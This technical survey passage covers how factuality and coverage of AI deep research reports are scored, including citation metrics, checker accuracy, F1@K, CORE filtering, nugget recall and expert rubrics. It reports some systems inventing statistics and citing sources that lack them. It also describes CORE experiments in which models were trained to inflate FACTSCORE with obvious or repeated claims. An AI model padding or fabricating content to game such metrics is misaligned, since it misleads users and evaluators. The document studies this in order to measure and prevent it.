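Half credit is crude because it gives the same score to a slightly wrong date and to a missing qualification that changes the meaning. Splitting sentences into smaller claims has much the same effect as partial credit. If a sentence gives the wrong year for Jensen Huang's founding of NVIDIA in California, a strict checker that treats it as one claim scores it 0, and a checker that allows half credit scores it 0.5. A checker that splits it into the founder, the year and the place scores it two out of three.

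None of these schemes gives more weight to a central error than to a trivial one. *DeepFact* has a scale that could supply the weights, but uses it only to decide which claims to check. The scale runs from 5 for a "backbone claim", without which the report's argument fails, down to 2 for minor context and 1 for irrelevant material. Suppose a report has one backbone claim and 19 minor ones, and only the backbone claim is wrong. With equal weights the report scores 19/20, or 0.95. With the scale as weights it scores 38/43, or 0.88, which is still high for a report whose main conclusion is wrong. Averaging reduces the effect of any single error, so it would probably be better to report central errors separately.

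*Thomson* labels each sentence by whether removing it would change the advice. But that label counts toward a separate relevance score, so it doesn't increase the penalty for a central error.

### Citation faithfulness and claim groundedness

The denominator raises a similar problem for uncited claims. Chen and colleagues, who studied how research systems revise their reports, use two measures. Let $E$ be the set of all claims in a report, $E_{\text{cited}}$ the claims with at least one citation, and $S$ the claims that their cited pages support. Then

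$$\text{citation faithfulness} = \frac{|S|}{|E_{\text{cited}}|}, \qquad \text{claim groundedness} = \frac{|S|}{|E|}.$$

If a report has 100 claims, cites sources for 50 and gets 40 of those right, its faithfulness is 0.80 and its groundedness is 0.40. Dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives the share of claims with a citation, here one half. The table applies this calculation to the results on one of the study's three sets of questions. The last column is approximate because the published scores are averages over many reports.

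| System | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Implied share of claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 71.7% | 56.4% | 79% |
| LangChain (open source) | 72.5% | 39.7% | 55% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 64.7% | 46.3% | 72% |
| OpenAI, o4-mini | 63.6% | 28.8% | 45% |

OpenAI's system and DR Tulu score almost the same on faithfulness, but OpenAI's system scores far lower on groundedness because more than half of its claims have no citation.

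Chen and colleagues describe groundedness as the share of all claims that external evidence can verify. But their judge reads only the pages cited for each claim, so an uncited claim counts as ungrounded even if it is easy to confirm. Groundedness therefore applies the citation standard to every claim, and it is a poor guide to how much of a report is false. DeepResearchEval, which searches for evidence itself, labelled 76% of the statements from OpenAI's system as Right. It used different questions and a different version of the system, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the system's groundedness score, but the gap is what one would expect if many of the uncited claims were true.

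Citation scores can also fall when the facts have little reason to change. Chen and colleagues asked the systems to revise their reports in response to comments that were only about format, such as a request for bullet points. On the same questions, OpenAI's faithfulness score dropped by 19.9 points and its groundedness score by 13.0. Part of the drop may come from new errors in the text, but much of it is probably due to citations that ended up beside the wrong claims.

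The evidence and citation standards rank some systems in opposite order. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested three open-source systems with a search-based factuality score and a citation score that combines how many claims have a citation with how many of those citations hold up. LangChain's system had the best citation score, 15.9 out of 100, and the worst factuality, 44.6. Smolagents had the best factuality, 58.2, but a citation score of only 4.8 because it rarely cited anything. None of the three would suit a user who wanted to check each claim, but a user who only wanted correct information would choose Smolagents.

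A research system often consists of several agents, such as one that searches, one that takes notes and an "orchestrator" that assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces each sentence with a failed citation back through these agents to the one that introduced the fault. It classes the fault as a hallucination if nothing that agent received supports the sentence, and as a citation mistake if the agent had the information but the citation was missing or incomplete.

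One study tested three leading open-source systems on 20 questions. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up about 31%, 11% and 95% of their errors, respectively. Multiplying the failure rate by the hallucination share suggests that roughly 13% of those sentences were hallucinations in AI-Q, 8% in MS-Agent and 88% in TrajectoryKit. So AI-Q scores 30 points higher than MS-Agent on citations but seems to hallucinate more. However, the difference between 13% and 8% is small for a sample of this size, and the automated labels matched human ones exactly on only 76% of 50 test sentences. TrajectoryKit is a clearer case, as its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. A low citation score can therefore reflect either untidy references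 or widespread fabrication.

### How DeepFact tested the experts

All these scores depend on correct labels for claims, which usually come from human experts. *DeepFact*, by researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, tested how good those labels are. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, received a report on each from one of three deep research systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students then labelled about 40 sentences per report, mostly those that were important to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. They applied the evidence standard, judging each sentence against the wider literature and not just the report's citations.

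A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew about the hidden tests, and their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% right.

Experts judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set correctly. Of those claims, 120 contained an inserted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts must have missed at least 33 of the errors, in reports that they had chosen themselves. The result doesn't mean that experts mislabel four in ten ordinary claims, because most of the claims in this test contained inserted errors.

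The researchers then had the students revise their labels in three rounds, with a stronger AI checker each time. The checker labelled the same claims and gave its evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The student decided which label was better supported, without being told how reliable the checker was. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 85% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

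The gain in the first round came from hidden claims that the student had got wrong and the checker had got right. There were 40 of these, and the students corrected 32. On another 23 claims the student had been right and the checker wrong, and the students kept their correct label on 19. Both had been wrong on 16 claims, and the students corrected none of those. If the improvement came only from taking a second look, they should have fixed at least a few. It seems that they needed to see new evidence, and the method can't remove an error that the expert and the checker share.

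### What a weak checker does to the score

The researchers used the revised labels to compare automatic checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports. SAFE judges each of its small claims from Google's search snippets. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that they repurposed as a checker. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, and asks follow-up questions about each document to find the details that decide the claim. When all three used GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval was right on 83.4% of claims, 27.5 percentage points more than SAFE and 14.3 more than GPT-Researcher.

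The two weaker checkers err in opposite directions, which matters more for an integrity score than their accuracy does. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that really are supported, $R$ the share of those that the checker passes, and $P$ the share of passed claims that are supported. The checker reports an integrity score of $\pi R / P$, the share of all claims it passes. In this test set $\pi$ is about 59%.

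| Checker | Accuracy | $R$ | $P$ | Integrity score it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | 31% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | 87% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The same claims would get an integrity score of 31% or 87%, depending on the checker. SAFE rejects most of the good claims because search snippets rarely contain the support for a technical claim. GPT-Researcher accepts nearly all the good claims but also about seven in ten of the bad ones, because it tends to treat a source on the right topic as support.

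Such errors don't entirely cancel out when an evaluator ranks systems. If a checker passes a share $R$ of supported claims and a share $f$ of unsupported ones, the true difference between two reports is multiplied by $R - f$. By this calculation, two reports that differ by 20 points would appear to differ by only about 5 points under SAFE or GPT-Researcher, and by about 13 under DeepFact-Eval. A 5-point gap is hard to distinguish from noise. The calculation also assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rate on both reports. If one report is more technical, the rates may differ, and a snippet-based checker could rank the better report second.

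The comparison may overstate DeepFact-Eval's advantage. Versions of it supplied the evidence in the second and third rounds of revision, so it helped shape the labels it was later scored on. The hidden claims don't have this problem, because their answers were fixed in advance, and no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on them. The test set is also unusually hard, with inserted errors and a deliberate surplus of doubtful claims, and SAFE would presumably do better on the simple facts it was built for. Still, DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher is unlikely to depend on a few odd reports, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 7.4 to 23.3 points when the researchers resampled the 15 reports.

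Better checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, or roughly $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

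## Sufficiency as an amount: counting supported claims

Once a checker has labelled the claims in a report, counting the supported ones takes no extra work. To use that count as a measure of sufficiency, an evaluator still has to decide how many supported claims are enough. Researchers have decided this in different ways since 2023, and the choice can reverse the ranking of the same reports.

### From a length penalty to a target

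FACTSCORE originally measured only precision, so texts with very different amounts of supported content could get the same score. In the results that Min (2023) released with the FACTSCORE code, two open models, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, scored 47.7% and 46.6%. But Alpaca's biographies averaged about 17 facts and Vicuna's about 51, which works out to roughly 8 and 24 supported facts per biography. Vicuna also declined 23% of the requests, while Alpaca answered them all. Min and colleagues recommended publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals next to the score.

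The released code also has a penalty for short answers, which doesn't appear in the paper's formula. If a text has $n$ facts and $n$ is no higher than a threshold $\gamma$, the score becomes

$$\text{precision} \times e^{\,1-\gamma/n}.$$

The default threshold is 10 facts, or about two sentences. A text with 10 or more facts loses nothing, one with 8 keeps 78% of its score, and one with 5 keeps 37%. A single safe sentence with one fact scores practically zero. The penalty is based on all facts, supported or not, so a model could avoid it by making things up, though this would lower its precision. It catches nearly empty answers but doesn't affect a research report with hundreds of claims.

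SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, used a target instead. Let $C$ be the number of claims checked, $S$ the number supported, and $K$ the target. In the notation of Song and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

and $F_1@K$ is 0 if nothing is supported. $R_K$ is recall at K, and $F_1@K$ is its harmonic mean with precision, which stays close to the lower of the two. Recall at K isn't recall in the ordinary sense, because no list of required facts stands behind it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user would want.

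VERISCORE kept this formula but counted only verifiable claims, whereas SAFE extracted everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Three annotators compared the two sets of extracted claims and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The number of verifiable claims per sentence varied widely by task. GPT-4 produced 0.03 when it wrote stories and 2.31 when it continued passages from non-fiction books. One target could hardly suit both, so Song and colleagues set K separately for each domain, at the median number of claims across all the models' responses. K was 11 for everyday chatbot requests, 21 for requests to explain something in lay terms, 26 for biographies, and 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for detailed factual answers.

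### What K assumes

Suppose a report makes $C = 50$ claims and $S = 40$ of them are supported, so its precision is 0.8. At $K = 30$, its recall is 1 and its $F_1@K$ is 0.89. When $S$ is no larger than $K$, the formula reduces to $2S/(C+K)$. At $K = 60$, recall falls to 40/60 and $F_1@K$ to 80/110 = 0.73. At $K = 120$, recall falls to 40/120 and $F_1@K$ to 80/170 = 0.47. The table compares this report with the two imaginary reports from the first section.

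| K | 10 claims, 10 supported | 50 claims, 40 supported | 100 claims, 80 supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The shortest report ranks first for K up to 12 and last from K = 13. Supported claims beyond K add nothing to recall, so the other two reports tie at K = 30 even though one has twice as many supported claims. An $F_1@K$ score therefore means almost nothing unless the evaluator also states K.

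The formula also assumes that every question in a domain needs the same number of facts, so biographies of a head of state and a minor footballer each need 26. Song and colleagues concede that short, direct answers lose points when competing models write at length, and they think it debatable whether longer is better. For example, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0. Another averaged about 9 and scored 43.5, which Song and colleagues attribute to its shorter responses.

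A median also makes the target depend on which models are compared. If an evaluator adds a few wordy models, K rises, and the scores of terse models fall even though their answers haven't changed. The median counts all claims, including unsupported ones, so models that invent a lot of facts raise the target for the other models.

The values of K above suit chatbot answers, but research reports are much longer. The next table applies the formula to five of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested in DeepResearchEval, counting "Right" statements as supported. It uses K = 21, the target for lay explanations, and K = 57, the median of the seven averages tabulated earlier. The results are approximate because $F_1@K$ should be calculated for each report and then averaged.

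| System | Statements supported / checked | Precision | $F_1@21$ | $F_1@57$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.7 / 57.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 / 87.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 19.2 / 25.1 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| OpenAI | 35.0 / 45.9 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 36.2 / 61.4 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

With the lower target, nearly every system has full recall, so the score is little more than precision on a different scale. With the higher target, DeepSeek drops well below Perplexity, though about three quarters of DeepSeek's statements are supported and only three fifths of Perplexity's are. Whether that is fair depends on whether 19 supported statements were enough to answer the questions, which the formula doesn't measure.

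### A raw count or a cap

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reject K. They call it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and argue that the median number of claims in models' answers is a poor estimate of how many an answer should contain. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but this doesn't apply to VERISCORE as published, because its formula caps recall at 1. They propose instead to report $S$, the number of supported claims, alongside precision.

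Their comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones supports reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had lower precision than its ordinary counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B (38.3% against 51.4%), but gave more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than the ordinary V3 on both measures, with precision of 44.7% against 55.0% and 27.0 supported claims against 30.7. A single combined score would hide that QwQ-32B gave more detail with less accuracy, while R1 was worse on both.

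A raw count also sets no point at which a report has enough content. A report with 400 supported claims scores twice as high as one with 200, even if the reader needed only 50. If a developer optimises a system for the count, the system is rewarded for adding true statements indefinitely. Scoring precision as well provides some restraint. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer responses are less precise, mainly because the model runs out of reliable knowledge. But a deep research system can always search for another true fact, so precision presumably does less to limit the length of its reports.

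A cap is a crude way to prevent unlimited padding, but it is closer to what "sufficiency" suggests. DEER's fixed targets have the same effect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues take a middle course when they train a model, including $\log(1+S)$ instead of $S$ in the reward. On that scale, going from 10 supported claims to 20 is worth about as much as going from 100 to 200. For a published comparison, reporting the raw count next to precision seems better, because it leaves nothing out and needs no K. For a single ranking, or for training, some cap or discount is hard to avoid, and an evaluator who uses K could at least show the results for several values.

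### Supported claims that add little

Neither choice helps if the claims are worthless. Counting gives every supported claim the same credit, which is most clearly a mistake when claims are repeated, obvious, vague or off topic.

Repetition is the simplest way to inflate the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by stating ten times that Biden is a human. Under $F_1@K$, with the target of 26 for biographies, 26 paraphrases of one safe fact would also get a perfect score, provided the extractor kept them as separate claims. The claim about Biden is also obvious, since it is true of any person. A filter for verifiable claims may not remove it, because anyone can verify it.

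Vague claims are harder to deal with because they can be useful. If a solar cell reaches an efficiency of 46.2%, "above 40%" is also true, and it earns as much credit as the exact figure with less risk of being wrong. But a claim can be too vague to check. Song and colleagues' annotators could not settle a claim that a journal had published a systematic review in 2019, because it didn't say which review. A system therefore gains from claims that are vague but still easy to confirm.

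Evaluators have handled off-topic claims inconsistently. FACTSCORE's human annotators could label a fact "irrelevant", and they did so for about 15% of the facts from Perplexity's search engine, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person being described. Judging by the published percentages, those facts counted against the score. SAFE had an automatic relevance check, but Song and colleagues found that it also discarded good verifiable claims, and they left it out of VERISCORE. Without such a check, off-topic facts can raise a score, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found in an early training experiment when they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney and included a disclaimer that details of his work were not readily available, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision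 and for detail. FACTSCORE's automatic checker would probably have rejected most of those facts because it looks for evidence on the subject's own Wikipedia page, but VERISCORE searches the whole web, where they are easy to confirm.

Filler can raise a score without containing a fact. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality*, added the words "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. Scores from several fact-checking models that compare a summary with its source rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as they did when a human corrected real errors. An LLM judge's scores hardly changed. Splitting a text into claims should give some protection, since a phrase like this contains no claim to extract.

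### How CORE filters claims

CORE is a filter that sits between the extraction of claims and the fact-check. It first gives each claim a weight according to how surprising the claim is. The evaluator writes a list of statements that would be true of any subject, for example that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A language model then estimates the probability $p(c \mid h)$ that claim $c$ is true given each of these statements $h$, and the weight is

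$$w(c) = \min_h \bigl[-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr].$$

If a claim follows from one of the obvious statements, its probability is close to 1 and its weight is close to 0. A claim with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6.

CORE next selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. Paraphrases imply each other, so CORE can keep only one. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, which an extractor might split into four claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. CORE keeps the first, which is the most informative and implies the rest. CORE also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the text they came from. Obvious claims get a slightly negative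 weight in practice, so CORE leaves them out.

Jiang and colleagues tested the filter by training language models to cheat. They trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and another to repeat safe facts. They did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker model.

| Biographies written by | FACTSCORE | FACTSCORE with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
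| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than the normal Mistral model, even though its output gives the reader almost no information. When the filter is applied, the normal biographies rank first by a wide margin. A second experiment is closer to how padding might occur in a real report. The researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in honest biographies, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals on plain FACTSCORE, but they never did when CORE was used.

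The filter can also lower the score of honest text. On medical questions, with SAFE as the checker, the score for normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of those answers may have contained padding, or CORE may have removed claims that deserved credit. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels to show which explanation was right.

CORE does less about vague claims. If a report gives both "46.2%" and "above 40%", CORE drops the second because it follows from the first. If the report gives only "above 40%", CORE keeps it and counts it as much as any other claim. CORE drops off-topic claims only if the evaluator adds an optional relevance check, which gives them zero weight.

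Jiang and colleagues used CORE to correct precision, but the same filter could correct an amount if an evaluator counted only the supported claims it keeps. The biography with 26 paraphrases would then have one claim, and its $F_1@26$ would fall from 1.0 to 0.07. None of the research-report benchmarks described so far filters claims this thoroughly. DEER does not discount repetition. DeepResearchEval's focus on main statements probably excludes many obvious claims, but the benchmark doesn't test for them. DeepResearch Bench removes some repeats.

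### Counting citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts supported citations in reports on 100 research tasks. The tasks cover 22 fields, and half are in English and half in Chinese. For each report, an LLM judge lists each cited statement and the page it cites. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the judge keeps only one, but the same fact with links to two different pages can count twice. The judge then reads each page and decides whether it supports the statement.

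Let $T$ be the set of tasks, $N_{u,t}$ the number of distinct statement–page pairs in the report on task $t$, and $N_{s,t}$ the number of those that the page supports. The benchmark calculates

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}, \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} N_{s,t}.$$

Effective citations are a raw count, with no target and no cap. PaperNotes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a summary of the version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, gives these scores:

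| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 78.3% | 165.3 |
| Doubao, deep research | 52.9% | 52.6 |
| OpenAI, deep research | 75.0% | 39.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 82.6% | 31.2 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 32.9% | 21.1 |

These systems date from 2025, so newer ones may well rank differently. Doubao has the second-highest count even though nearly half of its citations fail to support their statements. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives a rough total per report, about 211 citations for Gemini and 53 for OpenAI. So about 46 citations fail in a Gemini report and about 13 in an OpenAI report, although Gemini's accuracy is slightly higher. That difference would matter to a user who intends to check every link, but neither column shows it directly.

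Du and colleagues (2025) note that the high number of effective citations from Gemini's deep research system is consistent with its top score for comprehensiveness, which an LLM judge awards separately. Their other results suggest that the two measures are only weakly related. Gemini's system had 111 effective citations and OpenAI's had 41, but their comprehensiveness scores were close, at 48.5 and 46.9. Grok's system had 8 effective citations and scored 38.0, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, which had 33 and scored 34.1.

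## Sufficiency as coverage of what the question needs

Suppose a patient asks a research system about a newly prescribed drug, and the report makes 200 claims about the drug's chemistry. Every claim is true and well sourced, but none concerns side effects, so the patient still doesn't know what to watch out for. An evaluator who counts supported claims would give this report full marks for any target up to 200 claims.

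To detect missing content, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer contains, made independently of the report. The difficulty is in writing the list, since calculating coverage from it is trivial. Evaluators have made such lists by having assessors choose the facts, taking the claims from an answer they already knew, or asking experts to write a rubric.

### Facts chosen by assessors

The oldest of these methods comes from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003, assessors in its question-answering track scored free-form answers to "definition questions" by listing "nuggets". A nugget is a fact small enough for an assessor to decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains it. Assessors mark a nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is worth including but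 not essential.

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, revived the method for systems that search a document collection and write an answer of up to 400 words. A language model reads the relevant documents, drafts the nuggets and labels them. For the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", it produced 15 nuggets, nine of them vital. That the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms is vital, and that they grew wealthy from the trade is only okay. The main score in *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) is

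$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully contains}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}.$$

A nugget that the answer contains only in part earns nothing.

The same paper shows how one answer to the slave-trade query did on five sample nuggets from each of two lists. The automatic sample had four vital nuggets, and a model found two of them in the answer, which gives a score of 0.5. The sample edited by NIST assessors had only one vital nugget, and an assessor found it, which gives 1.0. Five nuggets are too few for a real score, but the example shows how much a score can depend on who decides which nuggets are vital.

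Requests to deep research systems usually have several parts, and the 2025 track moved toward requests of this kind. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 longer requests. Language models split each one into at most ten sub-topics, and human annotators then reviewed the lists. A request about the social impact of sport was split into nine sub-topics, including athletes' pay, inclusion, and the effect of equipment on a sport's popularity. Assigning each nugget to a sub-topic shows whether an answer covers pay at length but omits equipment.

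*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) adapts nuggets to cited reports in a framework called ARGUE. A nugget is a question with a set of acceptable answers, each tied to the documents that confirm it. Recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers with a correct citation. In a worked example, a journalist asks when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each became the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The assessor writes five nuggets. Five of the sample report's 16 sentences count towards precision, and all five are correct, so precision is 1.0. But three of those sentences answer the same nugget, about *Avatar*'s re-release in China, so the report answers only three of the five nuggets and its recall is 0.6. It omits both dates for *Avatar*, which the journalist had asked for.

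### Claims from a known answer

For some questions, an evaluator can start from the answer. LiveDRBench, the benchmark in *Characterizing Deep Research*, has 100 tasks, many of which its developers made by reversing an existing problem. For example, they might give the system a material's measured properties from a paper and ask it to identify the material and the paper. Other tasks ask for a complete list, such as every animated film that meets conditions on running time and reviews.

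The reference answer is a list of $m$ claims, some with subclaims that support them. The material's name is a claim, for example, and its source paper is a subclaim. Leaving out optional weights,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i\, r_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the system gives claim $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the share of that claim's subclaims that it also gets right (1 if there are none). A correct material with the wrong paper therefore scores zero, which guards against lucky guesses and memorised answers. Precision uses the same kind of sum but divides by the number of claims the system made.

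| Deep research system (2025) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.629 | 0.519 | 0.550 |
| Perplexity | 0.462 | 0.286 | 0.331 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.309 | 0.215 | 0.236 |

All three systems had lower recall than precision, and the gap was larger on tasks that asked for complete lists. On those tasks, OpenAI's system had a precision of 0.813 and a recall of 0.534, so most of the items it named were right, but it missed nearly half of those it should have named. The systems probably missed some items because they never searched for them. A 2026 presentation of *Characterizing Deep Research* compared each system's searches with the minimum set needed to find the answer. OpenAI's system covered 66% of that set, Perplexity's 52% and Gemini's 47%.

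A known answer can also be the wrong standard. *ReportBench* (2025) has systems write reports on topics that scholars have already surveyed, and measures the share of a survey's references that the report also cites. OpenAI's system had a recall of 0.033 and Gemini's 0.036. OpenAI's score is low partly because its reports cited only about ten works each, while the published averages imply that a typical survey cited more than a hundred. A report with ten references could not have scored much above 0.1 even if every one had matched.

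### Rubrics written by experts

Most requests for a report have no known answer, and many have requirements that the user never states. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues give an example close to the drug report: a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs even if nobody asked about them. Their benchmark, built mainly at the data company Scale AI, has 101 requests and 2,593 rubric items. Each item has a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark what an adequate answer must contain, and negative weights mark faults. A judge sets $m_i$ to 1 if the item is satisfied, 0.5 if partly satisfied and 0 if not, and the score is

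$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}.$$

A hypothetical rubric for the drug question might award 5 points for the main side effects, 4 for who should not take the drug, 3 for how it works chemically and 2 for its price, and deduct 5 for recommending an unsafe dose. The report with 200 chemistry claims scores 3/14, or 0.21. A one-page report that covers side effects and who should not take the drug, and earns 1 point for a vague idea of the price, scores 10/14, or 0.71. If it also recommended an unsafe dose, it would score 5/14, or 0.36.

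*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses a similar formula with yes-or-no verdicts and limits the result to between 0 and 100%. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's research system, and 26 specialists, including doctors and lawyers, developed the rubrics with help from a language model. The penalties are far heavier, down to −500 for dangerous medical advice, so one sentence of such advice can cancel all the credit the rest of the report earns.

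| System | ResearchRubrics | DRACO, overall | DRACO, breadth and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, deep research | 67.7% | 59.0% | 59.9% |
| OpenAI, deep research (o3 in DRACO) | 66.4% | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| Perplexity, deep research (Opus 4.6 in DRACO) | 56.6% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with search | – | 59.8% | 57.3% |

Perplexity's system comes last among the three on one benchmark and first on DRACO. DRACO tested a newer version, which may account for much of the change, but Perplexity built the benchmark from its own users' requests, so the result is weak evidence that its product is the best. Some of the design worked against Perplexity, since the developers chose requests where users had been dissatisfied and sent a task back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90%. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's system scores 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro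 as judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three judges put it first, but they disagree on whether OpenAI's o3 system beats Claude Opus 4.5.

Rubric scores rarely measure coverage alone. Sharma and colleagues include items on style and citations. In DRACO, about half of the items come under "factual accuracy", but nearly all of these require the report to state a particular fact correctly. A report fails such an item whether it omits the fact or gets it wrong. A low "factual accuracy" score may therefore reflect errors or omissions, and only a separate check of the report's claims can distinguish them.

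Published surveys are a cheaper source of rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA as having 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 rubric items per question, drawn partly from survey papers. Large collections like this are useful for training models as well as testing them. But with so few items per question, each one accounts for a large part of the score.

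### Important and minor facts

Vital labels and rubric weights both reflect that some omissions matter more than others. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) automates the whole procedure, from collecting the facts to weighting them. Its program retrieves documents about the question, and a language model extracts single facts from them using the method from VERISCORE. The program then groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group.

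A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the importance of fact $k$ is $\alpha \tilde r_k + \beta \tilde s_k$, where $\tilde r_k$ is relevance, $\tilde s_k$ is salience, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. Weighted recall is

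$$\text{Rec}^{w} = \frac{\text{total importance of the facts covered}}{\text{total importance of all facts on the list}}.$$

Suppose the list for the drug has two facts about side effects, rated 5 on both scales, and two about chemistry, rated 2 on both. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, each side-effect fact has an importance of 2 and each chemistry fact 0.5. A report that covers only the two chemistry facts has an ordinary recall of 2/4, or 0.5, but a weighted recall of 1/5, or 0.2.

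Jafari and colleagues tested six language models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection of varied writing instructions. The models are small or fairly old, and none is a deep research system. The table gives precision and unweighted recall, in percent.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
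| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

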